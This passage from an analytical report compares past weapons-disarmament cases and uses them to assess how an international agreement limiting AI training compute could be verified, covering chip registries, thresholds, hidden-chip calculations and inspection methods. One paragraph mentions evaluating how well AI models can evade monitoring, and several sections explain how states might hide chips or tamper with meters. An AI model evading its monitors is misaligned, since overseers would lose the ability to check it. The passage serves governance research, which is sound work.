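For Libya, both readings are partly right. The uprising gave other governments a reason to attack, and the lack of a nuclear weapon made it safer for them to do so. But Qaddafi's nuclear programme was so weak that he probably would not have had a bomb by 2011 even if he had refused the deal. When the uprising began, Libya still had almost half of its declared mustard agent and the munitions it had hidden, and these did not deter NATO. By disarming, Qaddafi probably gave up a small chance of a deterrent, and he may still have regretted the deal by October 2011.

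The United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018 while Iran was keeping its commitments, which is the clearest broken promise in any of these cases. The strikes of June 2025 are poor evidence that compliance invites attack, because Iran had been breaking the nuclear deal's limits for six years and the IAEA's Board had just found it in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. But Iran's breaches began after the American withdrawal, so the deal's collapse helped create the conditions for the war. The attacks of 2026 went well beyond nuclear sites to the country's leaders and armed forces, which suggests that a nuclear concession alone might not have prevented them.

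A government deciding whether to disarm may not care much about these distinctions, because it can expect other disputes with stronger states that a promise about its weapons does not cover. The United States and Britain could not reasonably have promised Qaddafi that they would stand aside whatever he did to Libyans. A narrower promise, not to reimpose the penalties for a weapon while the state stays disarmed, is easier to keep. The United States broke this narrower promise with Iran.

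### What other governments learned

North Korea has publicly cited Libya and Iraq to justify its nuclear arsenal. During the bombing of Libya in March 2011, it described Libya's 2003 disarmament agreement as "an invasion tactic to disarm the country". In 2016 its state news agency wrote that Saddam and Qaddafi "could not escape the fate of destruction" after giving up their nuclear programmes. But North Korea had tested its first bomb five years before Qaddafi fell, so his fall cannot explain why it built the arsenal and at most gave it another reason to keep its weapons.

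Khamenei mocked Qaddafi too, comparing the West's encouragement of him to "giving a child candy or chocolate", and said that Iran had stepped up its own nuclear work. Yet Iran accepted an interim deal in November 2013 and the JCPOA in 2015, and Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons less than two years after Qaddafi's death. Libya's fate did not stop governments from making such bargains, but it may have influenced their terms. Iran insisted on keeping its centrifuges, and Syria secretly kept some of its chemical weapons, so neither ended up as exposed as Libya. But both had other reasons to do this, and no published record shows that Libya was the cause.

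Castelli believes that states have learned from one another's experience and become much less willing to disarm. Her evidence is mainly what leaders have said, and leaders who want to keep a weapon have good reason to cite Libya. Minutes of a government rejecting a particular offer because of Libya or Iran would be stronger evidence. Other governments may have drawn a harsher lesson from the 2026 war than from Libya, but they have had little time to act on it.

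Miller credits the threat of sanctions with preventing many nuclear programmes, but he also worries about the effect of broken promises. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), he argues that American conduct towards Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran has made it harder for governments to believe that nuclear restraint will spare them punishment. He proposes that presidents consult Congress earlier and give it a chance to vote a deal down. He also proposes that Washington use export credits and clearer rules to help companies return quickly once sanctions are lifted, and that it put nuclear aims ahead of its other disputes with the same country.

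Export credits and clearer rules would address the reluctance of banks and firms, and linking disputes less closely might have helped Iran in 2018. The proposal about Congress looks weaker. Congress had such a chance in 2015 and did not block the JCPOA, but most Republicans opposed the deal, and a Republican president withdrew from it less than three years later. A vote protects a deal only if enough of the opposition supports it, which no procedure can guarantee.

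## Iraq and North Korea compared with the successes

Iraq after 1991 and North Korea after 1994 had several of the conditions that people credit for the successes, yet Iraq's disarmament ended in an invasion and North Korea built nuclear weapons.

### Iraq's secret disarmament

UN Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 set the terms of the ceasefire after the Gulf War. It banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) oversaw the dismantling of everything except the nuclear programme, which the IAEA handled. If Iraq broke the terms, the ceasefire would lapse. The Council also kept the trade embargo it had imposed when Iraq invaded Kuwait, and would lift it only after agreeing that Iraq had disarmed. Before the war Iraq had imported 70 percent of its food, medicine and agricultural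 chemicals, according to Pauly.

UNSCOM's teams supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions, as well as missiles and production equipment. At Al-Atheer, where Iraq had studied how to build a nuclear weapon, inspectors asked Iraq to either explain the site better or have it demolished. Saddam Hussein let them demolish its eight buildings.

Iraq destroyed much of the rest in secret in 1991. Hussein Kamil, the son-in-law who oversaw Saddam's weapons programmes, advised declaring only what the UN and the IAEA already knew about. Workers stripped a centrifuge laboratory at Rashdiya, removed the topsoil and built a replica without traces of enriched uranium. A 2004 CIA review, quoted by Pauly, found that Iraq had also destroyed most of the records that could have confirmed the destruction. Iraq therefore could not prove that its weapons were gone. South Africa had also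 dismantled its weapons in secret, but its uranium and plant records let inspectors check its account.

Iraqi leaders expected this approach to end the inspections and sanctions quickly. Tariq Aziz, a senior minister, feared that admitting to banned weapons would give the United States a pretext to attack. But fear of punishment does not explain all the early concealment. Just after the war, Saddam ordered work on centrifuges to resume. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran that work, at first thought Iraq was hiding things so that it could restart the programme later. By 1993 he thought the concealment was mostly a reaction to foreign pressure.

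In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had had a biological weapons programme but denied loading biological agents into any weapons. Kamil fled to Jordan on 7 August and told inspectors about biological warheads and a crash effort in 1990 to build a nuclear bomb. Iraq then led inspectors to Kamil's chicken farm, where it had left boxes of documents. The CIA later concluded that Iraq's major concealment ended in 1995. At the time, however, the new admissions made Iraq look like a skilled liar, and UNSCOM began asking to enter palaces and military sites.

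Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes how Iraq was trapped because further admissions and further denials both made sanctions less likely to end. She adds that the leadership had trouble getting its own officials to cooperate. Pauly thinks this puts too much of the blame on Iraqi mismanagement, because the United States gave Iraq little reason to think honesty would help. Both problems were real, and each made the other worse, since an official who feared Saddam had even less reason to volunteer a secret if revealing it wouldn't help Iraq.

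### Regime change and the road to war

In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, called for a new government in Iraq and said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq complied with its disarmament obligations. By then Saddam was telling his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." Iraq stopped cooperating on 5 August 1998. In October Congress passed a law making Saddam's overthrow official policy. The law came too late to explain the August decision, but it made Iraq more suspicious. The inspectors left in December, just before four days of American and British air strikes.

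In the compliance inequality, q had risen to equal t. If sanctions will continue whatever a government does, both equal 1 and (t − q)P is zero however painful the sanctions are, so tighter sanctions could not have helped. The weapons were also worth almost nothing to Saddam by then, because he no longer had any. Shortly before the inspectors left, he told his advisers, "We have nothing; not even one screw." But he could still protect his own safety, and some of the sites inspectors wanted to see belonged to his personal security services.

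*The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021) argues that the United States missed at least two chances to hold Iraq accountable while easing the suffering of its people. One was a plan in the summer of 1991 to deal with the humanitarian crisis separately from the weapons. France and Russia later wanted to lift sanctions in steps as Iraq complied. This would have let Saddam test whether concessions would bring relief, but it would also have rewarded a government that was still lying about its biological weapons.

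Inspectors returned in November 2002 under threat of invasion. Pauly concedes that his theory does not explain why Saddam, who had little reason to expect mercy, let them in. The inspectors began dismantling missiles that exceeded the permitted range by 30 kilometres. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles.

Debs and Monteiro, in *Debs Monteiro v Lake debate on Iraq War*, argue that the United States invaded mainly to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. If so, better proof of disarmament might have prevented the war. But President Bush had said in April 2002 that he had decided Saddam "needs to go", and the final American ultimatum told Saddam to leave the country. By then, probably no declaration would have satisfied Bush.

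Another explanation is that Saddam stayed vague to frighten Iran, Israel or rebels at home. Pauly found no new evidence for this in Iraqi records and thinks Saddam was mainly hiding his past programmes from the governments that were punishing him.

### The Agreed Framework

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 because the Soviet Union would not consider selling it reactors unless it did. It admitted inspectors to its main nuclear sites only in 1992, and their measurements of its plutonium did not match its declaration. When the IAEA demanded access to two more sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, but then suspended the decision. In 1994 it unloaded reactor fuel containing an estimated 20 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, and the Clinton administration planned an air strike. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, and North Korea's leader, Kim Il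 Sung, offered to freeze its nuclear program.

Under the Agreed Framework, signed on 21 October 1994, North Korea shut down a small reactor and the plant that extracted plutonium from its fuel, and stopped building two larger reactors. Pollack (2003), in *The United States, North Korea, and the End*, reports that the larger reactors could have produced about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for more than forty bombs. In return, the United States promised to arrange two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003. North Korea would get 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready.

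The order of steps was important:

1. North Korea froze its plants under IAEA monitoring, and oil deliveries began.
2. An international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), would build a significant part of the first new reactor.
3. North Korea would then let the IAEA establish how much plutonium it had made in the past.
4. The key nuclear components would arrive, and the old reactor fuel would leave the country.
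5. North Korea would dismantle its old plants before KEDO finished the second reactor.

This sequence protected North Korea from giving everything up before it received what it was promised. It also postponed the hardest inspections by at least five years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). Inspectors could easily confirm that a reactor was off, but they could not yet determine whether North Korea had hidden enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

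### Late reactors and irregular oil

Oil deliveries were better than North Korea's complaints suggest. The schedule was 50,000 tons in 1995 and 500,000 a year from 1996 (Congressional Research Service, 2002), or about 1.84 million tons by the end of July 1999. Jones (1999) told Congress in *Heavy Fuel Oil Delivered to North Korea Under the Agreed Framework* that 1.9 million tons had arrived by then. But deliveries were irregular for the first three years because KEDO often lacked money. At one point it was $47 million in debt, according to a U.S. Senate hearing.

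Congress contributed to the shortage. In October 1998 it was balking at $35 million for oil, and the Senate wanted to make the money conditional on North Korea not exporting missiles to states that sponsored terrorism. Cirincione and Wolfsthal (1998), in *Breach of Contract in Korea*, objected that the deal had never covered missiles. Congress was adding a new condition to oil that North Korea had already been promised in return for something else.

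The reactors were much further behind. KEDO poured the first concrete in August 2002 and could not have finished a reactor before 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. North Korea was partly responsible. The IAEA needed three to five years to check North Korea's plutonium, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Another KEDO delay* explains that the country's refusal to let the checks start would delay the reactor parts. North Korea cited the late reactors as a reason not to let them start. It kept to the freeze, and American-funded teams finished sealing the old fuel in containers in April 2000.

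### Enrichment, collapse and the bomb

In the summer of 2002, American intelligence concluded that North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. The Agreed Framework froze only the plutonium plants, but it also committed North Korea to carrying out a 1992 agreement with South Korea that banned enrichment plants. The programme therefore broke that commitment, though it was still years from producing anything. The CIA thought a plant might be working by the middle of the decade, and Pollack points out that North Korea had no operating plant to declare.

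American diplomats confronted North Korea in October and said a senior official there had admitted to the programme. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later called the intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework." In November KEDO decided to stop the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003 and restarted its plants.

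An article from the Arms Control Association argues that North Korea was playing tit-for-tat, cooperating when Washington did and retaliating when it reneged. The plutonium freeze fits that account, but the enrichment work fits less well because it probably began in the late 1990s and continued while relations were improving. North Korea may have been hedging against a broken promise, or it may never have meant to give up the bomb.

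The American response still looks like a bad trade. The fuel that North Korea could now reprocess held enough plutonium for three to five bombs, at about 6 kilograms each, while the enrichment plant did not yet work. North Korea tested its first device in October 2006, with a yield just under one kiloton. Talks produced a disarmament pledge in 2005 and another temporary halt, but no lasting limits. *North Korea Hinge Points* (Hecker and Serbin, 2021) estimates that the country had no nuclear weapons in 2000, enough material for four to six in 2008 and enough for about 45 in 2020. By 2020 much of that material was enriched uranium, so the worry about enrichment was justified.

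### The cases side by side

In this table, "yes" means a condition held while the government was deciding or complying. "Partly" means the condition was weak or held for only some of that time.

| Case | Pressure | Prior willingness | Credible assurance | Paid rewards | Great-power agreement | Verifiable endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Partly: sanctions mostly over apartheid | Yes: de Klerk saw the bomb as a burden | No: nobody tied relief to disarmament alone | Partly: sanctions ended, but for political reforms | Partly: joint action in 1977, exceptions later | Partly: inspectors could balance the uranium afterwards |
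| Libya | Yes: sanctions and fear of attack | Partly: willing to trade from 1999 | Partly: private messages, no security guarantee | Yes: most sanctions ended in 2004 | Partly: united over Lockerbie, but two powers handled the weapons | Yes: equipment to ship out |
| Syria | Yes: threat of air strikes | No: Assad kept some weapons | Yes: Russian protection | No: the main return was avoiding attack | Yes: until the chemicals left | Yes: declared chemicals to ship out |
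| Iran | Yes: oil and banking sanctions | Partly: wanted trade, kept its centrifuges | Partly: the next president could undo it | Yes: until 2018 | Yes: six powers negotiated together | Partly: measurable limits, but temporary |
| INF Treaty | Partly: American missiles in Europe | Yes: Gorbachev wanted cuts | Yes: both sides disarmed together | No: each side's return was the other's cuts | Yes: the two superpowers signed it | Yes: missiles to count and destroy |
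| START I | Partly: the cost of an arms race | Yes: both sides wanted smaller arsenals | Yes: each kept thousands of warheads | Partly: American aid for dismantling | Yes: the superpowers and Soviet successor states | Yes: agreed counting rules |
| Iraq | Yes: war, sanctions and air strikes | No: Saddam first meant to rebuild | No: sanctions outlasted the weapons | No: only limited oil sales for food | Partly: the Council split over relief | No: Iraq destroyed weapons and records unseen |
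| North Korea | Yes: a planned air strike in 1994 | Partly: froze plutonium, pursued enrichment | Partly: pledges that the next president doubted | Partly: oil came, reactors did not | Partly: China and Russia stayed outside KEDO | Partly: a visible freeze, but no account of past plutonium |

Pressure, great-power agreement and a verifiable endpoint were at least partly present in all six successes. Pressure and some great-power agreement were also present in both failures. Iraq lacked a verifiable endpoint because it had destroyed the evidence, so this absence is partly a result of the failure. No condition in the comparison was fully present in all six successes.

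The answer also depends on whether success means eliminating weapons or declaring them fully. Iraq did as well as Syria at eliminating its weapons, and neither government was willing, so strong pressure can be enough to get weapons destroyed. These two cases are also the best evidence that pressure causes disarmament, because neither government would probably have disarmed without it. But both declared too little, while South Africa, the most willing of the three, eventually gave the fullest account. The governments that most need outside enforcement may therefore make the least reliable declarations.

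North Korea looks much better on durability. Its plutonium freeze lasted eight years, while Iran stayed within the JCPOA's main limits for about three and a half. If Iran counts as a success until the United States left the deal, the freeze deserves similar credit until 2002, although North Korea was cheating on enrichment. Iran and North Korea both kept their plants and restarted them after losing the promised benefits. Libya was also disappointed with its rewards, but by then its equipment was in the United States.

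In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to his book, Pauly finds that concessions are most closely associated with more believable assurances. Iraq suggests a narrower claim, that a faint hope of relief may be enough to start disarmament but continued cooperation needs some actual relief. Saddam destroyed his weapons when he hoped for relief, and Pauly rates the assurance he had then as high. By August 1991 Saddam was complaining that he had received nothing, "not even a piece of bread," though he still made further concessions for years.

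### Disclosure after a change of government

Several governments' weapons secrets came out after a change of leadership. South Africa admitted its bombs under a new president who was negotiating the end of white rule. Libya reported its hidden chemical weapons after Qaddafi fell, and Syria began revealing Assad's after he fled. Much of what outsiders know about Saddam's decisions in Iraq comes from records that American-led forces captured in 2003. The undeclared Soviet SS-23s came to light through East Germany, a few months after its longtime leader lost power.

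New governments have good reasons to disclose. They can blame their predecessors, they want recognition and aid, and they may fear a hidden stockpile falling into the wrong hands. But these governments came to power in different ways. De Klerk belonged to the party that had built South Africa's bomb, and he disclosed it more than three years after taking office. Libya's and Syria's rulers were overthrown by force.

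Some governments have disclosed their weapons programmes without a change of leadership. Qaddafi opened Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, and Saddam gave up most of his remaining secrets in 1995. Both leaders had just learned that outsiders had obtained their secrets, Qaddafi's through intercepted shipments and recordings and Saddam's through a defector. Good intelligence can therefore sometimes bring about the same openness as a change of government.

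The pattern may also exaggerate how often governments hide weapons. Outsiders usually learn of a hidden stockpile only when a government falls, so a government that hid weapons and survived looks the same as one that declared everything. The cases are better evidence of when concealment is discovered than of how common it is.

### What eight cases can show

Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and eight cases cover at most eight of those combinations. Coincidences are also likely. If a condition had no effect but was present in 80 percent of all disputes, it would still appear in all six successes 26 percent of the time (0.8^6). With six such conditions, independent of one another, the chance that at least one would appear in all six successes is about 84 percent.

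The cases are not independent either. The United States was involved in all of them, and governments watched one another. *Lessons learned from the North Korean nuclear crises* (Hecker, 2010) reports that in October 2002 a North Korean minister told an American envoy that if North Korea disarmed under pressure, it would end up like Yugoslavia or the Taliban.

A few cases can still refute a general rule. Syria shows that a government can give up most of an arsenal unwillingly. Iraq shows that destroying the weapons may not end the punishment, and North Korea shows that a freeze can hold for years while the government's aims remain unsettled. The recordings of Saddam's meetings are better evidence of causes than the table, because they show what he expected to happen if he complied. No comparable records exist for North Korea, so explanations of its choices deserve less confidence.

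## What inspectors could count in an AI agreement

Inspectors could confirm the end of an INF missile by watching a crew destroy it. In AI, the closest equivalent to a missile is the specialised chip. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, often for months, and only a few companies can make them. The data centres that house them use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because outsiders can detect it, sellers can withhold it, and regulators can measure it.

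Training runs are harder to count than chips because training is only one use of the chips, which can also answer customers' questions or simulate the climate. Inspectors would need records of what the chips did and some way to check those records.

Other parts of AI are almost impossible to count. A better algorithm is an idea, and one researcher can carry it to another country. A finished model is a file of numbers called weights. A government could delete the file in front of inspectors and keep a copy, so inspectors could not verify that the model was gone.

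Governments could scrap the existing chips and the industry that makes them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They propose keeping the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, although a country that broke the agreement might then develop more advanced AI quickly. The JCPOA similarly left Iran its centrifuges.

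### Thresholds for training

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt progress towards AI far smarter than people. Their draft agreement bans any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Under the draft, no one may keep more than the computing power of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

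These limits are strict. By the draft's own figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the level at which the ban would start. Existing laws set higher thresholds, 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53, and crossing them brings extra duties rather than a ban.

The table shows how long two groups of chips would take to reach each threshold. It assumes that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and achieves 40 percent of that in practice.

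| Training compute | Where the threshold appears | 10,000 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Draft agreement, approval needed | 42 minutes | 18 days |
| 10^24 | Draft agreement, banned above this | 2.9 days | 5 years |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 29 days | 50 years |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 289 days | 495 years |

The last column shows why the draft can leave 16 chips unwatched. Their owner would need about five years to reach the banned level, at least with today's training methods.

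### Ten thousand hidden chips

Suppose a country owns a million chips and declares 990,000 of them. Its declaration is 99 percent complete, better than Libya's declaration of its mustard agent, and everything in it may be correct. The 10,000 missing chips could still carry out a very large training run:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days

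The country would have to keep the site secret for most of a year. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. After one year at that rate, the hidden chips could produce an equally capable model in about 48 days.

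Ho and his co-authors placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then studied three families of Llama models, made by Meta. The models within each family shared a training recipe but used different amounts of compute, which showed how much capability extra compute buys. The authors attributed the rest of the progress among leading models to better methods. On their scale this came to 0.297 points a year, and an average slope of 0.168 converts points into compute:

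e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because the three families gave different slopes. It ranges from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction each year, so after a year the 289 days could stay the same or shrink to six. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year, which would give 96 days.

A shorter run is also easier to hide. If inspectors and intelligence agencies had, for illustration, a 20 percent chance of finding the site in any given month, they would have about an 88 percent chance of finding it before the end of a 289-day run, but only about a 30 percent chance for a 48-day run. The drop would be steep at most plausible monthly rates. Finding the site late is also much less useful, because the owner may already have copied the weights elsewhere.

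The limit of 16 unwatched chips would shrink in the same way. At threefold a year, it would have to fall to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years. Scher and his co-authors warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, so they also want to restrict research on better training methods and verify this through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. Nobody has tested whether inspectors could tell what such people are working on, and this seems the weakest part of the plan.

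### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore not have covered them.

According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the company used. This suggests that outsiders cannot reliably work out the size of a training run from the model it produced. To verify it, they would need the developer's records or measurements from the data centre. McCandlish also said that Anthropic had recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOPs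 since June, although this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute, since small unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure was about "most" models, so the strongest ones could have used more compute. He thinks the outcome depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If a top model took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 operations.

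Nesov's point is sound, but it is reassuring only temporarily if efficiency keeps improving. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would cover more of the models that matter, but the 10,000 hidden chips could then reach it in only 29 days. A lower threshold therefore requires a more complete declaration of chips.

Developers have also discussed measuring the models themselves. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the data but pointed out that loss does not reflect the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Radar Digital cites three Claude Sonnet models that had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's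 capability index. Anthropic prefers to combine tests of what finished models can do with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI research they perform.

Such tests are closer to what governments worry about. But inspectors would have to be sure that the model they tested was the one in use, and that nobody had hidden a better one.

### Which checks exist and which need research

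*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: checking that declared chips are doing what their owners say, and checking that there are no undeclared chips. The IAEA and OPCW face the same problems of correctness and completeness. The paper, most of whose authors are at the American research institute RAND, describes six ways to do this, three technical and three that rely on people.

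Inspectors would start with a registry of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none left. New chips could be registered at the factory. The authors would track chips rather than search for secret data centres, because developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites. Chips bought before the registry existed are the hardest to trace. For those, Scher and Thiergart would combine sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, power data and challenge inspections.

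Power use can help inspectors find large sites. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them would draw about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. Infrared images can also show the heat. But Ansari notes that inspectors cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing by power data alone, and that no published study gives the false alarm rate. Software that also uses data on network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy in tests with cooperative users, but nobody has systematically tried to fool it.

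Inspectors could check what declared chips are doing in several ways:

- Network taps would copy the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work.
- Inspectors could rerun samples of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. If the declared jobs account for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few remain for a banned run. Nobody has yet built such a centre.
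- A limit on outside connections could let a group of, say, 128 chips answer users' questions but not exchange data fast enough to join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.
- Meters built into the chips would count operations directly. H100s already have such counters, but their makers designed them for fixing faults, and an owner could tamper with them.

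Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. They could also reveal hidden sites, much as Hussein Kamil's defection exposed Iraq's weapons work. But Baker and colleagues are unsure how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
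| Chip registry and on-site counts | Where declared chips are | Could start now | Misses undeclared chips |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who rented how much computing | Exists | Does not cover privately owned chips |
| Power and heat monitoring | Large sites | Exists in a rough form | Cannot identify AI training alone |
| Network taps and reruns | Whether the declared work is genuine | Needs research | Requires equipment both sides trust |
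| Meters on chips | Operations performed | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread | Owners may tamper with them |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything staff know about | Nearly ready | Depends on staff coming forward |

Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones an international treaty most needs are the least developed. The estimate for chip meters implies that they will take at least five and a half years to become widespread. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year over that period, it would be about 420 times lower by the end. Meters designed for today's thresholds could therefore arrive too late to be of much use.

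AI developers now mostly report on themselves. The EU's threshold relies on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic publishes how it divides its compute among uses and says it plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access to its systems.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every computing job for auditors. It argues that extra safeguards could keep the audit's error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. In the paper's example, a company cuts research on more capable models from 66 to 20 percent of its compute, a change that such an audit would easily detect. The audit would be much less adequate for enforcing a cap on training runs, because 6 percent of a million chips is 60,000, enough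 to perform 10^26 operations in 48 days.

### Inspection data from past treaties

The Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, has a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026, about 60 researchers, students and practitioners spent two days searching it for lessons about AI. Working in teams, they studied 99 verification mechanisms (individual provisions for checking compliance) in agreements from 1959 to 2015.

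Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?* that the parties to two-party agreements did the checking themselves in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements with more parties, international bodies did the checking in about 47 percent of mechanisms. Those bodies carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, although they ran only about a fifth of all the mechanisms.

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari add that international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. They recommend a new AI inspectorate that would continuously monitor power, chip exports and cloud use. It would automatically send inspectors after unusual readings, because states seldom demand a challenge inspection of a country that a great power protects.

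In *Trust but Quantify*, a third team (Wan, Miars and colleagues) scored how demanding each agreement's verification was, from 0 to 100. The six factors included the number of verification mechanisms, how deep inspectors could go and whether inspections were automatic. START I scored highest at 58.7, followed by New START at 56.8, the INF Treaty at 53.7 and the JCPOA at 48.8. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, scored 18.8. Agreements on more dangerous weapons averaged about 14 points more than the rest, but there were many exceptions. The team attributes the highest scores to political symmetry, meaning that both sides had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks.

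The JCPOA does not fit that explanation, since inspectors went to Iran and not to the six powers. The scores also depend on weights the team chose, although its online tool lets users change them. The scores measure what a treaty provides for, not whether anyone was caught violating it. The counts treat each mechanism as a separate case, so a few detailed treaties between Washington and Moscow probably supply many of the 61 two-party mechanisms. The teams also disagree about whether the 99 mechanisms come from 31 agreements or 33. The data describe well what negotiators have accepted before, but they are weak evidence about what would work for AI.

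Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge several problems with the comparison. The same chips can train a medical model or one that writes cyberweapons, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, not just whether a banned item is present. AI also changes every 6 to 24 months, so inspection rules would need constant revision. Staffing may be the most practical difficulty, because IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

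### Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Baker compared the main obstacles to AI verification with what states have accepted in nuclear arms control. Chip owners would fear spies, but nearly all states have told inspectors where their nuclear plants are, and the superpowers exchanged the locations of their missile bases. By rough calculations, inspections would directly cost no more than nuclear safeguards. AI has no tradition of inspection, but each of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one.

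Baker concludes that two preparations would reduce the problem to a size that states have managed before. Researchers would need to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without revealing what they are running. Governments would need to set up an incomplete system early, with powers they can expand quickly when they want to.

This optimism depends heavily on the research succeeding. Two years later, Baker and the RAND group judged that states could probably get around the technical checks until researchers had made substantial progress. The nuclear record is also least encouraging on finding undeclared sites, which the older IAEA safeguards repeatedly missed. AI development is also becoming several times easier every year, which uranium enrichment did not.

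In *Proving the Negative* (*War on the Rocks*, 2026), Daley objects that better monitoring can make agreement harder because, as Coe and Vaynman argue, inspections reveal more than compliance. Even brief reports that a laboratory's chips stayed within the rules might show how often it runs experiments, especially if a rival's AI combined those reports with satellite images and data on hiring and power use. The inspected state must also consider what future AI systems could infer from data the rival has stored.

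Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, leaving more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

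Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability, meaning monitoring that can confirm compliance and reveal almost nothing else, in a way the inspected state can check for itself. Baker asks for much the same thing, so the two disagree mostly about how likely it is to work. The INF Treaty's neutron detectors are an encouraging precedent, but inspectors used them to answer one simple question about an object that did not change. Inspectors at a data centre would have to answer many questions, repeatedly, about work that changes daily. Daley cites recent research that reduced leaks of unrelated information in six narrow tasks, and says nobody knows whether the approach would work against a determined government.

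An agreement could avoid much of this difficulty by having inspectors only locate and count chips, which reveals far less than examining what the chips compute. Inspectors could then tell how large a training run a country was capable of, but not whether it had carried one out.

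## Great-power interest, pressure and rewards in an AI agreement

An AI agreement would have to solve two problems that mostly arose separately in the past cases. The United States and China lead AI development, so they would have to hold each other to limits, as Washington and Moscow did under the missile treaties. They would also have to hold other states to limits they both supported, which is closer to what outside powers attempted in Libya, Syria and Iran. The two could punish a smaller country together, but no country is strong enough to punish either of them in the same way. If one cheated, the other's main response would be to stop observing the limits itself.

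### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

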